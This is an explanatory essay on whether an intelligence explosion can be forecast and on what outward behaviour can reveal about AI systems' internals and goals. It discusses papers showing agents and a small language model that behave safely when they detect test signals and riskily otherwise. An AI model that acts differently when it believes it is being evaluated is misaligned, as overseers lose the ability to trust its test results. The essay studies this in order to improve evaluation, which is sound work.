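# What outward behaviour can reveal about advanced AI, and how far an intelligence explosion can be predicted

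## The argument and the questions it raises

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence, driven by AI's own work on AI, that would fit years of progress into months or less. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, when no machine could contribute much to computer science. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies now use their best models to help build the next ones. The paper draws on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible but disagreed widely about how likely it is.

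One argument holds that nobody can forecast the details of an intelligence explosion with confidence, because nobody has observed one and very different kinds of AI could produce the same outward pattern of rising capability. "Outward" here covers whatever an observer can record without examining a system's internals: its inputs, outputs, actions and effects. The internals are its architecture, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the values it computes while running) and its training history.

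### Good's reasoning

Alan Turing had already thought it probable in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records in a timeline of early ideas. What Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, added was a mechanism. In steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
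2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

This does not make clear why the machine should be able to design something better than itself, and not merely design better than human engineers. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a reason in *The Singularity*. If people built the machine, then it is one of the machines that people can design. A designer better than people can design a machine better than any of those, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

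Even so, an endless series of better machines need not amount to an explosion. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10 per cent more intelligent, and each later gain is half the one before: 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than the one that built it, but the series levels off about 21 per cent above the first machine. Good's conclusion therefore needs a further premise about the size of the gains. Chalmers later called this premise the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes that thesis as the central issue and recasts it as a question about returns, or how much further improvement a given improvement in thinking produces.

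Machines also might not do everything they are capable of. Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, whether disasters, disinclination or active prevention. Good (1962) had already remarked in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, though he thought it probably did not.

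People often call the same transition "the singularity", but the word is ambiguous. Chalmers separates a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a core sense (Good's mechanism) and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. If computers design faster computers, and their speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, the intervals add up to four years and the speed at the end of them is infinite. Physical limits would intervene before then. Chalmers points out that this speed explosion is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming better at thinking, or better at thinking without becoming faster.

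### One curve and two mechanisms

Suppose outsiders know nothing about two AI companies except the score each publishes every quarter on a fixed set of tasks. The two companies' graphs are identical, with the score doubling in a year, then in six months, then in three.

At one company, a single program edits its own code, tests the altered version, keeps the edits that help and repeats the process. Each version edits better than the last. The other company runs many copies of a finished model as research staff, and none of them edits its own code. The copies propose experiments, write software, clean data and train a separate successor, which is roughly what human researchers did before them. The company then replaces them with copies of the successor. The second case is closer to what people in the field now expect. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part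 I)* describes the effective workforce of each leading laboratory growing from thousands to hundreds of thousands, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes copies adding the equivalent of millions of researchers.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, applies the term "recursive self-improvement" both to an AI that improves its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system. It also includes cases where humans still do almost all the work. Good had already written in 1962 that, with tight enough communication between machines, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

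Even if the graphs match, it matters which company is which, partly because the graphs may stop matching. The self-editing program stalls when its code has no inefficiencies left to remove, whereas the laboratory of copies stalls when experiments have to wait for chips. The two also have to be stopped in different ways. Taking away write access would halt the program but not the laboratory, where somebody would have to switch off the copies or cut their supply of computing power.

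Two systems or hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they yield the same observations under a stated procedure, so a different procedure may distinguish them. Quarterly scores cannot separate the two companies, but their electricity bills, which are also outward evidence, might, because thousands of copies use a great deal of chip time and one program may not. The argument is therefore strongest when an observer has only a graph, and it weakens as outsiders record more kinds of effect.

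### Three claims that do not entail one another

Discussions of this subject have often treated separate claims as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that people were mixing up three ideas: the idea that technology accelerates along smooth curves, which would let forecasters date future advances; the writer Vernor Vinge's view that nobody can predict what happens after minds greater than ours arrive; and Good's feedback loop. The mild forms of these ideas support each other, but the strong forms conflict, since nobody can consistently use a trend in computer chips to date the events of 2099 and also hold that the future after superhuman AI is wholly unpredictable.

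The argument about outward behaviour has three components of its own:

- Many designs: systems or research processes with very different internals could share one outward course.
- No precedent: nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.
- No detailed forecast: nobody can predict the details of one with confidence.

Chalmers's case for superintelligence counts against the inference that, because many AI designs are possible, no detailed forecast can be made. He leaves open how human-level AI will first arrive, listing brain emulation, artificial evolution and direct programming among the possibilities, and stipulates that intelligence is to be treated purely as a matter of behaviour. His conclusion that superintelligence will follow unless a defeater intervenes does not depend on any particular route. If his reasoning is sound, the variety of possible designs makes that forecast safer,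 because any one of them would be enough. The variety directly undermines only forecasts of the design itself. The claim that many designs are possible also has no bearing on precedent, because if it is true today, it would still be true the day after an explosion.

An event without precedent can sometimes be forecast, as an example from physics in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper shows. Before 2 December 1942 nobody had made a self-sustaining fission reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had stacked uranium and graphite bricks in layers, and Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57. That day, his team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, and at each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before one further pull of twelve inches, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight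 minutes, reaching about sixteen thousand times its starting level, before the team shut the reaction down.

Fermi had no precedent, but he knew the mechanism. Somebody with only the graph would have expected another plateau and missed how narrow the margin was. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the growth was slow only because 0.6 per cent of neutrons emerge after a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

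Yudkowsky disclaims any analogy between uranium and intelligence, and adds that nobody understands cognitive algorithms the way Fermi understood neutrons. The argument depends on this second point, though it is usually left unstated. A lack of precedent rules out a forecast only when there is also no adequate theory to base one on. We very probably lack such a theory for precise forecasts of AI progress. It is less clear that we lack one for coarse forecasts, such as whether improvements will compound at all.

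The remaining entailments also fail. Lack of precedent does not imply that many designs could set off an explosion, because the explosion would be just as unobserved if only one design could. Unpredictability does not imply lack of precedent, since seismologists have recorded many earthquakes and still cannot say on which day the next large one will strike. Nor does unpredictability require several possible hidden mechanisms, since the weather follows one known set of physical laws and still cannot be forecast in detail a few weeks ahead.

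The no-precedent claim also has a weakness in the word "observed". Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them.

### Whether, when, how fast, by what design and with what aims

"The details" of an explosion cover several questions, and Good answered them with very different degrees of confidence. He thought it beyond question that an explosion would happen, given an ultraintelligent machine. In his 1962 essay he guessed 1978 as the date; by 1965 he thought it more probable than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century, a sentence that Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. The 1962 essay defines "explosive" progress as far faster than anything before in any science, with giant strides every month in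 fields such as medicine. Good expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He left the question of aims open, on the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

The dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. This is evidence about Good's timing, but not about his conditional claim, which concerns what follows once such a machine exists. Years of ordinary progress before then can neither count against that claim nor support it.

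Similarly, knowing how fast an intelligence explosion would proceed does not tell us when it would happen. Yudkowsky sets out three possible regimes. In a "fizzle", each gain in intelligence leads to too little further gain, and progress dies away. In a "combustion", AI labour feeds gradually into the world economy, whose doubling time might fall to between a month and a year, a range he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. In an "explosion", a system uses its gains to make further gains on short timescales, without waiting for new chip factories. Good evidence about how much further gain each gain produces could rule out a fizzle but leave the year unknown, and Yudkowsky lists the date among the things that we probably cannot know.

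An intelligence explosion in full public view would show whether and when it happened and roughly how fast. But outsiders who had only the capability curve could not tell whether they had watched a self-editing program or a laboratory of copies. They also would not know the aims of the resulting systems. Yudkowsky holds that whether an AI's rise to great power turns out well depends strictly on its goals, and that a fast rise is neither good nor bad in itself. Conversely, an engineer with complete access to a system's design might understand exactly how it improves itself and still be unable to predict when an explosion would happen. The timing also depends on wars, laws and decisions to stop, and Chalmers grants that no consideration internal to AI can rule those out.

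### Testing a system and observing a process

The argument applies to two objects of study that call for different methods. The first is a single AI system, which an evaluator can give chosen inputs, restart, and run again a thousand times after changing one word. A behavioural or black-box test uses only the system's outward behaviour, while a white-box test also uses its internals. Here "many designs" means that differently built models could give the same answers, and the usual worry is about alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend.

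The other object is the whole process of AI progress, spread over companies, chips, people and successive models. It happens only once, so nobody can rerun it with one factor changed, and most of it takes place privately inside companies. Here "many designs" means different arrangements of who or what does the research, as with the two companies above.

Test results showing what a model can do do not, by themselves, establish how much it speeds up research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the existing data consist mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. Suppose tests show that a model writes code ten times as fast as people do, and that coding takes up half the time of a research project. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.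 Even infinitely fast coding would only double its pace. This is an example of Amdahl's law, one of several models of automated research that participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop considered. Nor does faster research establish that AI has become more capable, since a field can also speed up by buying more chips.

Better data on the process may not change people's minds. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid acceleration and people who expected a plateau could both explain contrary evidence without changing their views. For example, models at the time had difficulty operating a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected a plateau saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected acceleration blamed the software tools around the model, which they thought engineers would soon fix. Similarly, if no bottleneck has appeared, there may be none,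 or it may not have started to slow progress yet.

Looking inside a system means examining its weights and activations, while looking inside the process means examining company records of how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems designed, how often staff step in, and how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it. Benchmarks can give early warning and anyone can repeat them, but they leave out real working conditions. Company records reflect real use but tend to lag behind events. At the time of the workshop, outsiders' access to such information depended almost entirely on what the companies chose to publish.

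## Logical arguments: what identical behaviour leaves undetermined

The idea of judging a machine purely by its answers goes back to Alan Turing. In the test he proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages for a fixed time with a person and a machine in separate rooms. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which, regardless of how it arrives at its answers. Turing treated passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so an intelligent machine might fail.

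The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He first revised the Turing test, because human judges can be gullible. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to his two-hundred-line program, which imitated a psychiatrist mainly by spotting keywords and turning them into questions. Block therefore removed the judge and considered the stronger claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, "has the intelligence of a toaster".

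### A table of every conversation

Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a very large team of programmers writing down every one in which the second speaker replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores these conversations. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the questioner replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one at random and prints the fourth. The programmers thought of every reply in advance, including any clever puns.

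Such a table grows extremely fast as the conversation gets longer. If the questioner can choose from only ten remarks at each turn, and the programmers store one reply for each possible history, they need 10 replies for the first turn, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third, or 1,110 for all three. For 50 turns they need about 10⁵⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Real questioners can choose from far more than ten remarks. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, assumed arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for the hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

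Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If a machine without intelligence could have all the right behaviour, then intelligence cannot consist in that behaviour. He also gave an example that anyone could carry out. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other, and copies each opponent's moves into the other game. His play looks brilliant because he is using his opponents' skill.

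Block claimed only that some ways of producing the right behaviour rule out intelligence, not that every internal difference does. He imagined that we met Martians, traded with them and enjoyed their films, and that psychologists then found that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Block had conceded some differences in behaviour. A table compiled last year contains no sensible replies about this week's news, and every table limits how long a conversation can last. But an intelligent castaway would not know the news either, and no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

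Forecasters need to know what a good test result implies about questions that the test did not include, even if they leave the meaning of "intelligent" to philosophers. A much smaller table is enough to raise this problem. With only 500 stored answers, a system can get full marks on a published benchmark of 500 questions and match the score of a system that can solve such problems, but it has no answer to a new question.

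### Machines that no input can tell apart

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. Each of his machines has a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine reads one input symbol and moves to a state determined by that symbol and its previous state. Its output depends only on its current state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and observes the outputs.

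Here are two such machines, A and B. A starts in the state "even" and B starts in the state w.

| Machine | State | Display | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | even | 0 | even | odd |
| A | odd | 1 | odd | even |
| B | w | 0 | w | x |
| B | x | 1 | x | y |
| B | y | 0 | y | z |
| B | z | 1 | z | w |

Machine A tracks whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. Machine B counts the 1s in a cycle of four. If an experimenter enters 1, 1, 0, 1, machine A passes through even, odd, even, even, odd, while B passes through w, x, y, y, z. Both display 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

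They will agree on every other sequence too. At the start, A is in "even" and B is in w. Whenever A is in "even", B is in w or y, and whenever A is in "odd", B is in x or z. This pattern always holds, because a 0 leaves both machines where they are, while a 1 switches A between "even" and "odd" and moves B from one pair of states to the other. The display depends only on which pair B is in, or equivalently on A's state, so the displays always match. B also stores whether it is in w or y, but this never affects the display. Moore showed that for machines like these, merging the states that no experiment can distinguish gives a smallest machine with the same behaviour. An experimenter could at best discover that the box behaves like A, but not whether it contains A, B or an even larger machine.

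This is full equivalence, and a real test can never establish it by itself. A third machine, C, could behave exactly like A until it has received a thousand 1s, then jam at the next 1 and display 0 for ever, whereas A would display 1. Every test with a thousand 1s or fewer would give the same result for A and C. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results but would behave differently under some further experiment.

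An experimenter who knows how many states two machines have can test whether they always behave identically. If the machines have N states between them and behave differently, some sequence of fewer than N inputs will reveal the difference. For two ten-state machines with two input symbols, the experimenter can try all 2¹⁹ sequences of nineteen inputs, about half a million, restarting the machines each time. But the number of possible states doubles with every bit of memory. A device with 100 bits can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and any modern AI system has vastly more memory than that. A known limit on memory therefore makes full equivalence testable in principle, but the test is far from practical for such systems.

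### The same actions from opposite goals

Moore's machines have no goals, but we often want to know what an AI system is trying to achieve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot determine this from behaviour alone, even knowing what the agent would do in every possible situation. The paper is about AI systems that learn human preferences by watching people, but its proof uses no facts about humans, so it applies equally to people watching an AI.

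In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, a policy, π, specifies the agent's action in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 that represents how much the agent wants to take it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof, which they call trivial, uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

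Consider a robot that turns left at every fork. Three explanations of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann construct fit it perfectly:

- The robot wants to turn left, and chooses the action it wants most.
- The robot wants to avoid turning left, and chooses the action it wants least.
- The robot wants nothing, and turns left regardless.

Watching the agent at more forks will not help, which makes this problem worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward also leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but that is harmless because its preferences stay in the same order. If an agent plans perfectly, observers can learn more about its goals by watching it in more kinds of environment, but this may fail when they do not know how well it plans.

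We can still predict the robot's next turn. But if it had a new planner that reliably achieved whatever goal it has, it would keep turning left under the first explanation and start turning right under the second, and under the third nobody can say what it would do. We cannot work out which explanation is correct from even a perfect record of its present behaviour. This matters for an intelligence explosion because one of its effects would be better planning.

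Similarly, somebody trying to help the robot could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about unknown reward functions to show that, whatever the helper does, the result falls short of the best achievable by at least half the worst possible shortfall under at least one reward function.

The other example comes from poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She can call or fold, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confident play that he does have them. The two possible goals are exact opposites for this decision, but calling is rational under both.

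Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, one that estimates her chances from the cards and one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour. Reading her program shows what she wants only if the variables mean what their names suggest, which somebody has to check. In a brain or a neural network, the variables have no names.

People would normally find out by watching Alice play other hands, especially ones where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works for humans. It works because we already assume a great deal about how people think. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as reasonable and cannot come from observation alone. Similarly, when a chess program beats every champion, we assume it is trying to win rather than trying to lose and being extraordinarily bad at it. That assumption seems very safe, but it is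 less clear which assumptions are safe for a system whose competence is uneven or whose goals resemble nothing in our experience.

### Systems that respond to the test itself

A system may also behave differently when it detects signs of testing. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in ordinary use. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 simulated runs each in the test layouts, the two versions failed 0.009 and 0.008 per cent of the time. In ordinary use, the first failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the second in 48.4 per cent.

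Santos-Grueiro's theorem is a general statement of what went wrong. The evaluation regime is the finite testing procedure, which determines the interaction histories (sequences of inputs and responses) that an evaluator can see. The signal is any information available to the system that correlates with the regime, even if it is not explicit or fully reliable. Guardrails are a signal, and the format of a question or a standard preamble about safety might be one too. A hypothesis specifies how the system would behave across all histories, given the signal. The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that gives each possible test record the same probability as the true hypothesis does.

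The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on the signal.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on all the histories in the test and disagree on some history outside it.

No behavioural test within that regime can therefore tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a test record depends on how likely the signal is, what the evaluator does and how the system responds. The first two are the same under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption so are the responses. Every record therefore has the same probability under both, so no rule for interpreting the records can favour one over the other, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

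The conclusion is little more than a restatement of the third assumption, which stipulates two hypotheses that match throughout the test. The proof does not need the second assumption, but that assumption explains how such a pair could arise in practice, and measurements of evaluation awareness in trained models provide direct evidence about it. The third assumption is logically easy to satisfy, since for any well-behaved policy we can describe another that departs from it somewhere outside the test. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce a policy that departs in this way. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional and explicitly does not claim that compliant systems are deceptive or that behavioural tests are useless.

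A second result of Santos-Grueiro's is more useful to people who design tests, because it limits how much behaviour can change between testing and use. It assumes that test and use are equally likely and that the signal is the system's only clue to which one it is in. Let I be the mutual information between the signal and the situation, a measure of how much the signal reveals. In natural units, I is 0 if the signal reveals nothing and about 0.69 if it always reveals the truth. The probability of any action can differ between test and use by at most √(2I).

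If I is 0.005, for example, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. An action that never appeared during testing could still make up a tenth of the system's actions in use, which might be disastrous if the action is dangerous enough. If I is 0.69, the limit is above 1 and so rules nothing out. The signal includes everything the system observes, so the test inputs themselves have to look like the inputs of ordinary use, and removing an obvious preamble is not enough.

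Santos-Grueiro also demonstrated this kind of behaviour in a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model was expected to give one label in the test setting and a different one in ordinary use. It did so in 100 per cent of cases with the original wording of the signals, but in only 15.9 per cent with 2,880 reworded signals that had the same meaning.

The first figure shows that one model can behave in two ways depending on a signal. The second is weaker evidence than it looks. About two thirds of the outputs under reworded signals were malformed and contained neither label. Of the 960 that contained one, 959 had the cautious label meant for testing, whichever setting the signal indicated. Santos-Grueiro interprets the drop as a switch of policy in about 84 per cent of cases, but most of those were breakdowns in the output format. A tester who varied the wording would quickly have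 noticed that something was wrong with this model.

### What limits on resources, simplicity and wider testing exclude

The usual response to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Block suggested ways of shrinking it, such as limiting conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but admitted that they only postpone the exponential growth in its size. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search. One could therefore define intelligence as responding sensibly without such an explosion. Block answers that accepting this definition concedes his point, because it imposes a condition on internal processing.

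He is right about the definition, but an outside observer can accept this and still learn something about a machine's internals from its behaviour and the limits on its resources. We know from physics that no computer on Earth contains 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. If a machine converses sensibly for an hour about whatever a stranger raises, we can therefore conclude, without opening it, that it is not searching a complete table and must compute its replies in a way that needs less storage. This eliminates an enormous number of designs that logic alone would allow.

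Resource limits are good at excluding systems that store a separate response for every input, but they do little to exclude the designs that evaluators worry about most, which do one thing under one condition and something else otherwise. Machine C, which jams after a thousand 1s, has only 1,002 states and fits into ten bits of memory. The agent that takes shortcuts through the lava needs only to compare the density of guardrails with a threshold.

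If A and C would both produce the same test record, it is reasonable to bet on A because it is simpler. One standard formalization halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If C takes twenty more bits to describe than A, it starts with about a millionth of A's probability. This is a reason to expect a machine to keep behaving as it has so far, but C has a great many variants, one for each possible stopping point, and their probabilities add up.

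But Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not identify goals. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any planner and reward function that explain a policy can generate that policy with very little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The explanation "it wants nothing and follows this policy regardless" is only slightly longer than the policy, so it is close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds no more than a couple of minus signs, so an account that attributes the opposite goals to somebody is about as simple as the correct one.

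Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the correct account of a human is probably more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to include the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proofs also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the favoured explanation is a single symbol. Penalising explanations that take longer to run does not help, because a planner that ignores its goal runs about as fast as the policy.

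Simplicity therefore helps in choosing between predictions of behaviour, but much less in choosing between goals that predict the same behaviour. Santos-Grueiro doubts that it helps even with predictions when the system is a language model, because ordinary training methods produced the two-way model without difficulty. This shows that such training can produce a conditional policy when someone intends it, but how often it does so unintentionally is an empirical question.

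More varied tests shrink the indistinguishability set. A test with 1,001 ones exposes machine C, and a layout without guardrails exposes the careless agent. Evaluators do not have to guess which variation matters if they can draw test cases at random from ordinary use. Ten layouts drawn this way would catch the careless agent with a probability of about 99.9 per cent. A system that fails in 0.3 per cent of cases has only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 random trials without a failure, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This reasoning puts an upper limit on the failure rate, which is often what people want to know. It requires no knowledge of the system's internals, but it does not single out one hypothesis.

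The ceiling on the failure rate holds only under conditions like those of the trials. Ruling out a failure that happens once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure. The most serious failures may also depend on situations that evaluators cannot safely stage, such as real control over a power grid. The problem is worse for an intelligence explosion, because nobody can draw random test cases from a period that has not happened yet.

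### If two systems agreed on everything

Machines A and B will always respond identically to every possible input, so someone who cares only about effects has no reason to prefer one to the other. B's hidden count poses no secret danger, because by construction it never affects anything outside the box. If two AI systems were equivalent in this sense, the same person would lose nothing by being unable to tell them apart. The difference could still matter to people with other concerns, including Block, who wanted to know whether a machine thinks.

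However, full agreement between systems is always relative to a list of inputs and outputs. The two companies with identical graphs, for example, might have had different electricity bills. The list also has to include whatever might happen to the systems later.

Changes to the machines themselves are an especially important case. Suppose an engineer adds a lamp to machine B that lights up when B is in state y. Machine A has no corresponding state, so the two machines now visibly differ, although no input could distinguish them before. Equivalent systems may also diverge once they start to edit themselves. They would issue the same editing commands, but if they are built differently, a command to delete a particular component may improve one and cripple the other.

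However, internal differences between two equivalent systems do not affect a separate successor if the systems write out its complete design. Both write the same design, and anyone who follows it gets the same successor.

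## Experiments on trained models: the same outputs and different internals

Somebody designed machines A and B to agree on every input, but training can also produce such pairs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The task is small enough that the researchers could examine everything the networks do.

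### Two networks that draw one skull

Each network takes a pixel's position (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Each neuron also produces a number for every pixel, and plotting those numbers shows that neuron's contribution.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose one or more of fifteen images at a time as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that generated the images. The site set no target, and one line of images happened to lead to a skull. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues kept the layout of the first and gave it new random weights. They then trained it to reproduce the skull using stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting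 weights in small steps to reduce errors.

The two networks produce final pictures that look the same, but the pictures from their internal layers differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The other network's internal pictures are a patchwork, with no sign of symmetry in the twelve layers before the output.

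Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some single weights opens the mouth or makes one eye wink, and the result is still recognisably a skull. In the other network, changing a weight distorts the picture. The two networks give the same output for every input, but editing them reveals a difference, as with the lamp added to machine B. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

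A system that edited its own weights might therefore make large improvements by varying the first network but none by varying the second. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. A model's counting would be fractured if it used one mechanism to count bricks and another to count apples, and entangled if the kind of object also interfered with the count. They argue that such a model would generalise poorly where training data are sparse, and would have to learn the same improvement several times.

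The evidence that large models have this problem is much weaker. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but in another three trials it always gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. These are only six answers from an old model. A later model that gets both sums right might have a single mechanism for addition, or several that now cover more cases, and we could not tell which from the answers alone.

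One objection to the skull experiment is that the second network might contain the same tidy features spread across combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked at such combinations, and also changed many weights at once in random directions, but still found disorder. They admit that they studied a toy domain. The experiment shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internals after ordinary training, but not how often this happens in large models.

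Models rarely agree on every input in practice, and researchers more often have several models with nearly equal scores. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained fifty image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard test, their average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the standard test was a very poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

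D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in a system for detecting eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more among the versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the versions predicted probabilities about equally reliably on all four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many models with equally good scores on the usual test.

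They could find these differences by testing a wider range of inputs, without examining the networks' internals. The skull networks are a harder case because there are no further inputs to try.

### Whether capable models converge

The variety of possible designs would matter less if training pushed all capable models towards similar internals. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations (the activations a network produces for a given input) converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and it applies even if the models have different architectures or one learns from text and another from images.

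According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues measured whether different models place the same items close together. Suppose researchers give 1,000 photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they list the ten other photographs with the closest representations, and they do the same for its caption. If four items appear on both lists, the overlap is 0.4. Unrelated models would have an average overlap of about 0.01.

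Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities between items, not just the nearest neighbours. CKA gives 1 when the two patterns match perfectly. Gröger and colleagues re-examined both kinds of measure in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that scores can rise simply because models are larger or because researchers compare many layers. They corrected for this by comparing the real scores with scores for shuffled items, where any similarity is due to chance. The upward trend in CKA and other global measures then largely disappeared, but the trend in neighbour overlap remained. More capable models therefore agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the items are.

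The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the global trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the highest score across layers. Shi, Han and colleagues conclude there that global convergence remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internals of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. Networks with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864 on the CKA measure, compared with 0.612 for trained networks, so some of the similarity comes from the shared architecture rather than from anything the models learned about the world. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the comparison deserves more weight than the exact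 figures.

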